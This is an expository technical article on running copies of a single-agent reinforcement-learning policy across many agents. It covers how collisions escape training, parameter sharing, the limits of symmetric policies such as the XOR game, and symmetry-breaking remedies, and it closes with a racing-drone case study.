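# Running copies of a single-agent policy in a group: shared policies and collisions between agents

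## What it means to copy one agent's policy onto many

Copy deployment means training a control policy for a single agent, such as a robot, vehicle or program, and then running copies of it on many agents at once without further training. Training one agent is much simpler than training a group, and copying a neural network takes almost no effort. But the agents then have to share corridors, roads or airspace, and single-agent training does not reward a policy for avoiding other agents.

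Suppose a hospital runs two identical delivery robots on the same policy. Alone in the building, either robot takes the shortest route, never touches a wall and always arrives. When the two enter a narrow corridor from opposite ends, each drives forward, as training rewarded it for doing, and they meet in the middle with no room to pass. Neither robot is faulty, but their training never included another robot in the corridor.

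### The decision problem for one agent and for several

A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observation $o$ to an action $a$, written $a = \pi(o)$. The designer assigns a numerical reward $r(s,a)$ to each step based on the state $s$ and the action, such as −1 for every second on the road and +100 for a delivery. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

Both fit into the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of one agent making decisions in sequence:

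$$\langle S, A, P, r, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes late reward worth less than early reward.

With several agents acting at once the model becomes a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, write it as

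$$\langle N, S, \{A^i\}, \{R^i\}, P, \gamma \rangle$$

with a set of agents $N$, and an action set and a reward function for each agent. The important change is inside the functions. The next state, $P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^{|N|})$, and each agent's reward, $R^i(s, a^1, \dots, a^{|N|})$, can now depend on what everybody does.

Homogeneous agents have the same dynamics, the same kinds of observation and the same available actions, so that $A^i = A^j$ for every pair. They can still differ in current state, goal and even physical size, as they do in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026). A stricter notion applies to the whole game. *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (2022) defined a homogeneous Markov game, and *MASkillBlender* (2026) restates the definition. In such a game,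 $P(Ms' \mid Ms, Ma) = P(s' \mid s, a)$ for any permutation $M$ of the agents, and the rewards are permuted in the same way. The 2022 paper proves that one shared policy can then perform as well as separate policies, provided each agent's observation contains the whole state from its own viewpoint. In Markov games generally, a shared policy can perform worse.

That theorem shows only that *some* shared policy is as good as any set of separate ones, and the policy somebody tuned in an empty corridor may not be that policy. The corridor is symmetric in the theorem's sense, since swapping the robots' names changes nothing, yet the robots still crash.

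What that person solved was a single-agent projection of the game. Fernandez and colleagues give every agent a fixed default policy $d^j$, typically doing nothing, and define the projection for agent $i$ as the MDP that remains when all the others follow theirs:

$$P|_i(s' \mid s, a^i) = P(s' \mid s, a^i, d^{-i}(s))$$

where $d^{-i}(s)$ stands for the default actions of all agents except $i$. The saving is large. Ten robots with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, joint actions at every step, while the projection has five. The choice of default also matters more than it might seem. A robot that stands still in the middle of the corridor is an obstacle, and a planner will route around it or wait. In their grid experiments, Fernandez and colleagues therefore start each agent outside the grid, so that an agent planning alone finds it clear. Training in an empty building amounts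 to the same assumption, that the others are parked somewhere out of the way. The paper warns that autonomous vehicles could collide if each assumes the others do not move, and it goes on to measure how much of its solo reward an agent keeps when everyone plans like this.

### Copying, sharing and separate training

Three practices can put a trained policy on every robot in a fleet, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

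In copy deployment, the designer solves the single-agent problem, freezes the policy and installs it on every agent. No agent trains alongside another that reacts to it.

In parameter sharing, the robots train together. People confuse it with copying a single-agent policy because both end with one network on every robot. *CoRL-MPPI* (2025) is a typical case of parameter sharing. Its robots move in a common space, each observes the relative positions of its nearest neighbours, and the experience of all of them trains a single policy, with collision avoidance as one term of the reward. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) does this with up to 64 simulated cars in a scene, so each car has encountered copies of its own policy many thousands of times before it is tested.

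Separate training gives each agent parameters of its own, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$, and lets all of them learn at once. In the notation of *Zero Collapse* (2026) the agents' joint behaviour is a product,

$$\pi_\theta(a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(m)} \mid s) = \prod_i \pi_{\theta_i}(a^{(i)} \mid s)$$

and each agent's update involves only the gradient of its own factor, with the other agents treated as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing, because the others are learning too. Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point to this as the main difficulty of the approach: the same action in the same observed state stops having the same consequences.

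Hahn and colleagues avoid the difficulty by combining single-agent learning with repeated copying. In their simulation of fish fleeing a predator, one fish learns while the others swim on fixed policies, and after each episode the program copies the learner's network to all the others. Following a 2016 pursuit-evasion study by Maxim Egorov, they call training one instance and copying it to a homogeneous group "a valid way" to train. This does not support copying a policy that trained alone, because their learner spends every episode among recent copies of itself.

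Single-agent training can also be mistaken for parameter sharing. *Parallel Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Visual Quadrotor Navigation* (Saunders, Saeedi and Li, 2022) describes training one policy on the experience of up to 74 simulated drones, many of them in the same virtual arena. The drones could neither see nor touch each other, so each was in effect alone, and using many of them only sped up data collection (training time fell from 3.9 hours to 11 minutes). Whether training is single-agent depends on whether the agents can affect one another, not on how many are in the simulator.

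### When copying is exactly right

There is a class of problems in which copying loses nothing at all. Suppose the state breaks into one local part per agent, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_N)$, and both the transitions and the total reward split along the same lines:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_i P_i(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i), \qquad R(s,a) = \sum_i r_i(s_i, a_i)$$

The left-hand condition is called transition independence, and *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) defines it in this product form. When both conditions hold, the expected total reward is a sum of $N$ terms, one per agent, and agent $i$'s term does not depend on what any other agent does. Even a central controller that sees everything cannot raise agent $i$'s term above $V_i^*(s_i)$, the best that agent $i$ could achieve alone. If every agent follows a policy that is optimal alone, every term reaches its maximum, so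 the policies are jointly optimal. If the agents also have identical $P_i$ and $r_i$, with any difference in their goals written into the local state, then one policy is optimal for all of them. For example, a thousand robots that each mow a separately fenced lawn meet these conditions, so there is no reason to train them together.

Copying a single-agent policy onto many agents can work poorly even when the agents don't affect each other's transitions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) studies agents whose transitions are fully independent but whose reward is joint and submodular, meaning roughly that each additional agent adds less than the one before. For example, two search drones may each pick the room that would be best for a drone working alone. If they pick the same room, they waste a flight, even if they never get in each other's way.

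A collision can break either half. As a penalty it turns agent $i$'s reward into

$$R^i = r(s_i, a_i) - c \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ touch}\,]$$

and whether $i$ and $j$ touch depends on $s_i$ and $s_j$ together, so no sum of one-agent terms can reproduce it. As a physical event it breaks the product, since a robot's next position now depends on whether another robot is standing there. The same thing happens to agents that plan and do not learn. In *CollisionGAT* (2026), every agent computes a shortest path on a map of the fixed obstacles, using the standard search algorithm A\*. Each route is clear of obstacles, and the routes still cross one another.

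Theorists have loosened the independence condition in two ways, but neither justifies planning separately for each robot in the corridor. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) allows the other agents to shift an agent's transition probabilities by at most $\delta$, where $\delta = 0$ means full independence. But a robot blocking the next cell reduces another robot's chance of moving forward from one to zero, so no small $\delta$ is enough, however rarely the two meet. In *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, Chen and Peng (2025) study when the value of a given joint policy is exactly a sum of local values, assuming the rewards are also a sum of local rewards. For two agents, they prove that this holds for all such rewards if and only if the joint transition matrix is a weighted combination of independent ones, $\sum_k x_k P_A^{(k)} \otimes P_B^{(k)}$, with weights that sum to one. Some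 systems with interacting agents meet this condition. But the result only covers evaluating a given policy, and an agent's share of the value in a group may differ from what it would earn alone, so the result doesn't justify optimizing the agents one at a time.

### Four places where a collision can go missing

A training set-up has to include contact between agents in the observation, the dynamics, the reward and the score. A designer can include it in some of these and not others, so a reader who knows only that a policy "was trained with other agents present" can't tell which of them included contact.

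Saunders and colleagues left other drones out of the observations, the dynamics and the reward. They hid the drones from each other's depth cameras and made the simulator ignore overlaps between them. The reward was −100 for hitting a wall and +3 for every step without a crash, with no reward or penalty for touching another drone. On real drones, the cameras would show the other drones. The policy might well treat a neighbour as a piece of wall and steer away, but a neighbour, unlike a wall, can fly towards the drone.

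These setups were designed for fast training, and switching off contact between copies is a normal way to achieve it. NVIDIA's *[isaacsim.core.cloner] Isaac Sim Cloner*, the documentation of a tool for duplicating objects in the company's robot simulator, describes a built-in function that prevents clones from colliding with each other but still lets them collide with shared objects such as the ground. Many training copies can then occupy the same patch of floor. Problems arise only when someone takes the trained policy out of that simulator and runs several copies on a floor where they can collide.

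Hahn and colleagues' simulated fish see their nearest neighbours but can pass through each other without penalty. A fish earns +1 for each step it survives and −1000 when the predator catches it. Because a crowd distracts the predator, the learned policy steers towards other fish. This is a sound result about flocking, but the same policy would probably cause pile-ups among robots with solid bodies. The score would not reveal this problem, because the researchers compared training runs by how long the learning fish survived.

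How a simulator physically handles a collision is a separate choice from what the agents observe, how they are rewarded and how they are scored. Cornelisse and colleagues' simulator can ignore a contact, stop the cars involved or remove them from the scene. They let cars drive on after a crash, the least realistic of the three options, but each car still observes the others within 50 metres and loses 0.75 per collision, against a gain of 1.0 for reaching its goal, and the score counts every contact. Removal can discourage collisions even without an explicit penalty, because a removed car can no longer reach its goal.

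Even a score that counts collisions depends on the definition of a collision. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) defines a collision on a grid as a robot trying to enter an occupied cell, or two robots trying to enter the same cell at once. Two robots that meet head-on and try to swap places therefore collide. In the grid of Fernandez and colleagues, agents collide only if they end up in the same cell, so a swap doesn't count. The robots in the hospital corridor collide under both definitions if the number of free cells between them is odd, but only under the 2025 definition if it is even.

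### Why a small risk per pair becomes a large one

Tests tend to use few agents, so they can also miss collisions between them. Suppose any two agents have a 1% chance of touching during an episode, independently of other pairs. $N$ agents form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the chance of at least one contact is $1 - 0.99^{N(N-1)/2}$. The chance that one particular agent touches any other is only $1 - 0.99^{N-1}$.

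| Agents | Pairs | Episodes with a contact | Chance for a given agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 4% |
| 10 | 45 | 36% | 9% |
| 20 | 190 | 85% | 17% |

Twenty trial runs with two robots would have an 82% chance of showing no collisions, yet a fleet of ten on the same policy would have a collision in more than a third of its episodes. The two right-hand columns are both commonly called collision rates, but for ten agents they differ by a factor of four, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one it is. The rate also depends on how it is averaged. One crashed car is half of a two-car scene but a tenth of a ten-car scene, so Cornelisse and colleagues report the share of cars that collide both per scene and pooled over the whole dataset.

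Real encounters are not independent, and air-traffic researchers have measured the effect. *Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models* (Sunil, Þórðarson and colleagues, 2018) predicts conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close within five minutes, by multiplying the number of pairs by a probability per pair. The formula was 97.6% accurate against simulation when traffic was spread evenly over the sky. It predicted far too few conflicts when aircraft crowded into a narrow band of altitudes, because the chance that two aircraft were close in height had doubled, and too many when most aircraft flew in similar directions. In both cases the probability per pair was wrong, but conflicts still grew with the number of pairs as predicted. That probability also falls as the airspace gets larger, so conflicts grow more slowly than the number of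 pairs if a fleet spreads out as it grows.

The chance of conflict also depends on how the traffic is already spaced. *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity* (Kendall and Clarke, 2026) models streams of aircraft that are already spaced apart when they enter a sector, so their arrival times depend on one another. The paper's approximation, which treats the streams as independent, overstated the chance of conflict by roughly 24% in the worst case.

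Copying one policy onto several agents also makes their choices correlated, which usually makes collisions more likely. Identical robots on similar errands tend to take the same shortcut and the same side of the doorway. For the two hospital robots, a collision is almost certain if both are in the corridor at once, so the risk of collision is roughly the chance of that happening.

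## Why identical agents are given one policy, and what it cannot do

Designers accept these correlated choices because a single policy takes little computation to train and little memory to store, and is easy to extend. In *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) trace parameter sharing to a 1993 paper by Ming Tan, and its use with deep neural networks to 2017. Parameter sharing has since become the usual choice for teams of similar agents. For example, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) share one policy network wherever the agents have identical observation and action spaces, and report that this makes learning more efficient.

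### What one network saves

When ten robots share a network, each time step gives it ten new examples to learn from, and anything useful that one robot discovers changes the behaviour of all ten. This matters most when success is rare. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, simulated eight warehouse robots, four for each of two shelf colours, that earned 1 point for delivering a requested shelf of their own colour and nothing otherwise. The team's total return rose from 0.28 with a separate network for each robot, which meant it had barely learned to deliver anything, to 20.88 with one network for each colour.

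Sharing one policy also keeps memory use from growing with the group. Two hundred agents with their own networks need two hundred sets of parameters, and Christianos and colleagues found training them infeasible. With 30 agents, each training step took almost twice as long when every agent had its own network as when the agents shared a few networks.

The saving in computing time is less certain, because a shared network still has to process every agent's data. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, timed the updates over a million training steps. For a simulated cheetah whose joints were split between two agents, updating one shared network took 4.9 seconds, compared with 8.6 seconds for two separate networks. For a humanoid split between 17 agents, the shared network took 71.3 seconds and the separate networks took 76.7.

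One policy also lets an operator add agents at run time, since a new robot only needs another copy. This works only if the policy's input has the same length however many agents are present. A network designed to take the positions of exactly three other robots cannot accept a fourth. A policy trained alone meets this condition because it has no input for other agents.

### Improving one agent while the others stay put

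With a shared policy, the training program collects the experience of all $n$ agents, works out from each agent's experience how the network should change, and averages the results. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, worked out what this average amounts to. Let $\hat V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the expected reward of an agent picked at random that follows $\pi_1$ while all the others follow $\pi_2$. Then the shared update follows the gradient

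$$\nabla_{\theta_1} \hat V(\pi_{\theta_1}, \pi_{\theta_2}) \quad \text{at } \theta_1 = \theta_2 = \theta$$

The program takes the derivative only with respect to the first argument. In effect, it gives every agent the current policy, picks one agent at random, changes that agent's policy to increase its reward while the others keep theirs, and then copies the improved policy to everyone.

Copy deployment lacks this step. Single-agent training improves $\hat V(\pi_\theta, d)$, where $d$ is the default behaviour of the absent or parked agents. The designer then runs copies of $\pi_\theta$ together, so the group's value is $\hat V(\pi_\theta, \pi_\theta)$, which was never measured during training.

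A small calculation with the hospital robots shows the difference. Suppose they reach opposite ends of the corridor together, one enters with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. Each earns 1 if exactly one of them enters, 0 if both wait and −8 if both enter and crash. The first robot's expected reward, and its slope in $p$, are

$$V(p,q) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q - 8pq, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial p} = 1 - 10q$$

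A robot that trains alone faces $q = 0$, so the slope is always 1 and training pushes $p$ up to 1. Two copies of the trained robot crash every time and earn −8. Under parameter sharing, $q$ equals $p$ after every update, so the slope falls to zero at $p = 0.1$ and training settles there. The robots now crash in only 1% of encounters, but both wait in 81%, and the average reward is only 0.1. A pair in which one robot always enters and the other always waits would earn 1.

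So shared training removes most of the crashes without reaching the best outcome. Vadori and colleagues call the points where it settles shared equilibria, meaning that no single agent could gain by changing its policy while the rest keep theirs. They prove that repeated improvements of this kind lead to an approximate equilibrium in a finite number of steps, under a condition they call extended transitivity. Roughly, the condition is that if a new policy does better against copies of the old one than the old one does, it also ranks higher on some overall scale of skill. Games in which strategies beat each other in a cycle, like rock-paper-scissors, have no such scale.

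### When sharing loses nothing

The homogeneous Markov game, mentioned above for its symmetry, comes with three conditions in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*:

1. All agents have the same action set, and the state splits into one local state per agent, $s = (s^1, \dots, s^N)$, with the same set of possible local states for each.
2. Transitions and rewards have that symmetry, so renumbering the agents changes only the labels.
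3. Each agent's observation determines the whole state, and permuting the agents permutes their observations.

If $J$ is the expected total of the agents' average reward, the theorem reads

$$\max_{\pi^1, \dots, \pi^N} J(\pi^1, \dots, \pi^N) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \dots, \pi)$$

The proof swaps two agents, $i$ and $j$. Because the game is symmetric, there is an optimal way to play in which $j$ does after the swap what $i$ did before it. By the third condition, $j$ also observes after the swap what $i$ observed before it, so both agents can use the same function from observations to actions.

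Both sides of the equation are maxima of the group's performance, so finding the policy on the right means optimizing it in the joint game, not with one agent alone in an empty building.

Whether a good shared policy is available for the hospital robots depends on the third condition. If each robot observes which end of the corridor it is at, one policy can make the robot at the east end go first and the robot at the west end wait. The condition fails if each robot observes only that another robot is ten metres ahead, because the two observations are then identical.

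Training may not find a good shared policy even when one exists. The same paper tested a softer form of sharing, in which agents keep their own networks but repeatedly average them. This helped when communication during training was limited, but sometimes hurt when communication was full, for instance in a predator-prey task. The paper suggests that the averaging hurt because it reduced exploration.

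Agents with identical bodies or a common goal are not necessarily interchangeable. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat two agents as the same type if some relabelling exchanges them, along with their actions and observations, and the value of *every* possible policy changes only by the same relabelling. In their two-agent example, both agents receive the reward $r(a_1, a_2) = a_1$, but only the first can affect it, so they are of different types. Wang and Lawry also distinguish the symmetry of a game from the symmetry of the agents' policies. A symmetric game can have a best solution in which the agents behave differently, and one shared policy may be unable to produce it.

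### The XOR game

The simplest game of this kind has two agents, two actions and no state. Both agents earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call it the XOR game, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. If both agents run a policy that picks action 0 with probability $\alpha$, they succeed with probability

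$$2\alpha(1-\alpha) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose two agents share one policy and succeed only if one chooses 0 and the other chooses 1. The best they can do is each flip a coin, which succeeds half the time. If the shared policy is deterministic, both agents make the same choice and always fail, however long the policy trains. Two separate policies solve the game easily, because one agent can always choose 0 and the other can always choose 1.

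The XOR game also shows that the theorem on homogeneous games needs one more condition. If both agents have the same single local state, the game meets all three conditions as written, yet sharing a policy halves the reward. The proof compares a state with the version in which two agents are swapped, but swapping agents that are in the same local state changes nothing. The theorem can be relied on only when agents' local states differ. Solid robots cannot stand in the same place, so their local states differ if they include absolute positions.

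With more agents the loss can grow exponentially. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an even number $n$ of agents who each choose 0 or 1. They earn 1 only if agents 1 to $n/2$ all choose 0 and the rest all choose 1, or the reverse. Separate policies can earn 1 every time. Under a shared policy that picks 0 with probability $\theta$, each of the two winning patterns has probability $\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$, so the expected reward is

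$$J(\theta) = 2\,[\theta(1-\theta)]^{n/2}$$

The product $\theta(1-\theta)$ is largest at $\theta = 1/2$, where it equals 1/4, and therefore

$$J^*_{\text{share}} = 2 \cdot \left(\tfrac14\right)^{n/2} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

For four agents this is 1/8 of the optimum, and for ten it is 1/512. (*Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* describes the same game with only one winning pattern, for which the best shared policy would earn half as much.)

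Part of this collapse comes from the requirement that *particular* agents match each other. If any even split counted, regardless of which agents were on which side, a shared policy would succeed far more often. Many practical problems have a different requirement, such as sending $n$ robots to $n$ charging docks, one to each. Fu and colleagues call this the permutation game. A shared policy does best when each agent chooses a dock uniformly at random, which succeeds with probability $n!/n^n$. The table compares the best success rates for a shared policy whose agents all have the same observation and choose independently.

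| Agents | Fixed halves must differ | Any even split | One agent per dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 31% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 25% | 0.04% |

These games last one step, and agents in the same building rarely have exactly the same observation. To test a longer task, Fu and colleagues built a grid world called Bridge, which resembles the hospital corridor. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow crossing, and each must reach the other's starting point. A cell holds only one agent and the agents cannot swap places, so one has to step aside. At every step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal. Separate policies reached the optimal score of −0.48, while a shared policy scored −0.64, a penalty one third larger. Racing drones that trained alone have a related problem when they all choose the same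 racing line.

### Giving each agent a number

The simplest remedy is to add an identifier to each agent's observation, usually a list of zeros with a 1 in the agent's own position. The agents still share parameters, but the policy can now learn that agent 1 goes and agent 2 waits. In the Bridge game, adding the identifier was enough to raise the shared policy's score to the optimal −0.48.

Terry and colleagues prove that identifiers remove the limit in principle. Once agent $i$'s observation $\omega$ becomes the pair $(\omega, i)$, no two agents can ever have the same input. A single policy can then reproduce any collection of separate ones:

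$$\pi^*((\omega, i), a) = \pi_i^*(\omega, a)$$

Fu and colleagues tested shared policies with and without agent identifiers in battles from the video game StarCraft, where each unit is an agent. On a map where five marines face six, the shared policy won 89% of games with identifiers and 35% without them, while separate networks won 44%. On MMM2, a map that mixes several kinds of unit, the shared policy won 91% with identifiers and 92% without them, while separate networks won 13%. Fu and colleagues recommend always including agent-specific information in the policy's input.

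The proof shows only that a suitable policy exists. Christianos and colleagues found that one network may struggle to learn it when agents need very different behaviour. In their test, agents had to move to a landmark of their own colour but could not see that colour, so only the identifier indicated where to go. With 30 agents in five uneven colour groups, separate networks scored −388 and a shared network with identifiers scored −722, where scores closer to zero are better. In a similar test with ten agents, the researchers gave the shared network more parameters as they added colours, and it still failed. They conclude that updates for one agent were overwriting what others needed, and that capacity was not the problem. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the same weakness to all agents being coupled through one representation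 and one optimization process.

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shared network with and without agent identifiers. The agents moved on grids of up to 32 by 32 cells towards a single goal, and an episode counted as a success only if all of them reached it. With identifiers, the agents coordinated reliably on small, sparsely filled grids but failed on large or crowded ones. They did not coordinate reliably at any density without identifiers.

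Identifiers also remove some of the flexibility that made sharing a policy attractive, since a network trained with four identifiers has none for a fifth robot. They don't help a policy that was trained alone, because it never learned to act differently based on an identifier. A designer who wants to keep such a policy has to make the agents act differently through a rule outside it, as aircraft collision-avoidance systems do to break ties between two aircraft.

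### Sharing only among similar agents

If agents need different skills, a designer can train a few policies and share each within a group. Christianos and colleagues automate the grouping. Before the main training, all agents act at random, and a pair of networks learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward. The first network receives only the agent's identifier and compresses it into a few numbers. The second makes the prediction from those numbers and the agent's observation and action. Since only the identifier distinguishes one agent from another, agents with similar dynamics and rewards end up with similar numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then uses these numbers to sort the agents into groups.

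In the warehouse with 16 robots of two kinds, this grouping gave a return of 32.3, compared with 21.3 for a single network with identifiers and 1.0 for a single network without them. On the coloured-landmark task with 200 agents in four groups, grouping gave a return of −2,523, compared with −4,086 for a single network with identifiers.

A single shared policy can fail when the agents' jobs differ. In Zhong and colleagues' humanoid, 17 agents control dissimilar parts of the body. A shared policy failed to learn at all, while separate policies, updated one after another so that each could adapt to the previous update, learned to walk.

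But grouping cannot help two identical robots in a corridor. They have the same dynamics and rewards, so the clustering puts them in the same group, where they still share a policy. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this limit for identical agents that need to take on different roles. They suggest repeating the clustering once the agents have started to behave differently, but something else must first cause that difference.

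### Random numbers that every agent can see

Chance can make identical agents act differently. A shared policy may already flip coins, and private coin flips work well where agents can safely wait and try again. If each of the two hospital robots enters the corridor with probability $p = 0.1$ per round, at least one enters in 19% of rounds, and in about 95% of those rounds only one does. The pair waits about five rounds on average. But an aircraft cannot stop in the air and flip again, and in a single round private coins never beat the one-half limit, no matter how many each agent flips.

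The limit disappears if the agents show each other their random draws before acting. Each agent draws a string of $k$ random bits and broadcasts it. All of them sort the strings by the same rule, and each takes the role that matches its place in the order. The draws must be separate because identical agents would react identically to a single shared coin flip.

This works whenever the strings are all different. The first agent can draw anything, the second must avoid one string out of $2^k$, the third must avoid two, and so on:

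$$P(\text{all different}) = \frac{\binom{2^k}{n}\, n!}{2^{nk}} = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{i}{2^k}\right)$$

With four agents and four bits each there are 16 possible strings, and the probability is

$$\frac{15}{16} \cdot \frac{14}{16} \cdot \frac{13}{16} \approx 0.67$$

The best shared policy without communication would solve the four-agent permutation game 9.4% of the time. Giving each agent eight bits would raise the success rate from 67% to about 98%. For two agents with one bit each, the formula gives 1/2, the same as with private coin flips, so the gain comes from longer strings.

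Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, prove that in the permutation game identical agents with $k$ random bits each cannot beat this probability. They build on Dana Angluin's 1980 result that identical, nameless processors cannot break symmetry by any deterministic method. Intuitively, processors that start in the same state and receive the same messages are in the same state after every step. Broadcasting random draws also allows group behaviour that independent policies cannot produce, such as choosing (0,1) half the time and (1,0) the other half. Wang and Lawry exclude common random signals from their framework for this reason, and note that these signals could change which agents count as the same type.

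Patil and colleagues then built the idea into a neural network. At every time step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 that all the others can see. The network uses attention, which weights the different parts of the input, and each agent ignores agents with lower numbers than its own. The agent with the highest number therefore considers only the tasks, while the agent with the lowest also considers every other agent. All agents still share the same parameters.

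This network succeeded every time on the XOR game, and also with three players and three actions. Standard methods with a shared policy never succeeded when agents took their most probable action. When agents sampled from the policy instead, they succeeded in 50% of two-player games and 22% of three-player games, as the formulas above predict. One other method also reached 100% by letting agents act in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones chose. However, somebody has to supply the order, and Patil and colleagues point out that agreeing on one poses the original problem again.

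The second set of experiments tested whether a policy trained with four agents could run on teams of two to eight. In one task the agents had to spread out over landmarks, and in the other they collected food that reappeared in random places, with penalties for collisions. The policy scored better than the two other methods that could also handle different team sizes. In the food task, however, a version that ignored the random numbers did about as well. The random placement of food already put the agents in different situations, so they did not need the random numbers to act differently. The results give only total reward, which includes collision penalties, so they do not show how often agents collided.

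For the third test, Patil and colleagues trained a policy on a StarCraft battle with five units per side, then ran it without further training on a battle with eight. It won 49.7% of the larger battles. A version without the ranking won none, as did a version that replaced the ranking with unstructured noise inside the network. This suggests that the order among the agents mattered and that randomness alone was not enough. The ranking hurt performance on the original battle, where the policy won 83% of games with it and all of them without it.

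The method has so far been hard to train on larger symmetric problems. A network trained with two players and three actions failed completely when a third player joined. With five players, training did not converge even when the researchers added intermediate rewards. Random play rarely produces a winning combination in such games (3.8% of the time with five players), so the network has few successes to learn from. The method also assumes that every agent receives every other agent's number within a single time step, which may not happen in a fleet with slow or unreliable radio links.

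## Racing drones that were trained alone

In a drone race, identical machines fly the same course at the same time, which makes racing a good test of running copies of one policy together. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind trained racing policies in several ways for *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), then raced copies of each policy against one another in simulation. The policies trained alone flew the fastest laps, but when four copies of one raced together, they collided at the first gate 85% of the time.

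### The track, the drones and the reward

The track is a 75-metre circuit with seven square gates, each 1.5 metres wide. A race lasts three laps, or 21 gates. Two of the gates are stacked, and a drone flies through the upper one, then dives and flies back through the lower one. The drones weigh 220 grams, measure about 20 centimetres across and reach 22 metres per second. They start one metre apart on an arc, all at the same distance from the first gate, so four drones spread over three metres have to converge on an opening half as wide.

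Fifty times a second, the policy sets the drone's total thrust and its three rates of rotation. Its input is the drone's own position, velocity and orientation, plus the corners of the next two gates. Policies that train with other drones also receive the relative position and velocity of each opponent. The single-agent policy does not, so it cannot detect other drones.

The reward at each step is

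$$r_t = (d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.005\,\lVert\omega_t\rVert - r_t^{\text{prox}} + 0.01\,\frac{N - (\text{rank}_t - 1)}{N}$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the next gate in metres, $\omega_t$ the rate of rotation, $N$ the number of drones and $\text{rank}_t$ the drone's current place in the race. Progress dominates. At the average racing speed of about 15 metres per second, a drone gains 0.3 points per step by moving forward, while being first of four instead of last adds only 0.0075. The penalty $r_t^{\text{prox}}$ applies only when another drone is within 20 centimetres, and at 15 centimetres it is still only about 0.03.

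A collision usually ends the episode for the drones involved, with a penalty of a little over 1. A crashed drone also loses the much larger reward it would have earned by continuing to fly. At average speed, with the study's discount factor of 0.985 per step, that reward is about $0.3/(1-0.985) = 20$ points. A drone that trains among others therefore has a strong incentive to avoid them.

### The training regimes

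All the policies learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They differ mainly in which other drones are present during training:

- **Single-agent:** one drone flies alone.
- **Independent PPO:** four drones train together from the start, each with its own network. This is separate training in the sense used earlier.
- **Fictitious self-play:** one learner races against saved earlier versions of itself. The program saves a version every 100 training iterations, about 55 in total, and picks recent ones more often.
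- **League-play:** the opponents are past versions of the learner with 75% probability, and otherwise come from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these trained alone and sixteen come from independent PPO.

The pool exposes the learner to opponents unlike itself, including fast ones that never give way. Geles and colleagues adapted the idea from league training in StarCraft II.

League-play also begins with a form of solo training. At first the learner can't see the other drones and can fly through them, and the gates are twice their normal size. The opponents become visible and solid later, as the gates shrink. The method therefore keeps the flying skill of a single-agent policy and adds a second stage of training. The run takes about 27 hours on one graphics card, not counting the training of the pool.

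### Racing against copies

Geles and colleagues tested four policies from each regime in races where every drone used the same policy. They varied the group from one drone to eight and ran 64 races per policy at each size, with different starting positions.

The single-agent copies all chose the same racing line and, because they started at equal distances from the gate, reached it at nearly the same time. If 85% is the share of four-drone races with a first-gate collision, and the six pairs of drones collided independently, each pair would have had a 27% chance of colliding. Eight drones form 28 pairs, so at that rate they would get through the first gate without a collision about once in 7,000 races.

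Averaged over all group sizes, the crash rate was 77.99% for single-agent policies and 23.30% for league-play. These averages include solo flights, in which a drone cannot collide with another drone. If each group size counts equally and no solo flight crashed, the averages for groups of two to eight would be about 89% and 27%.

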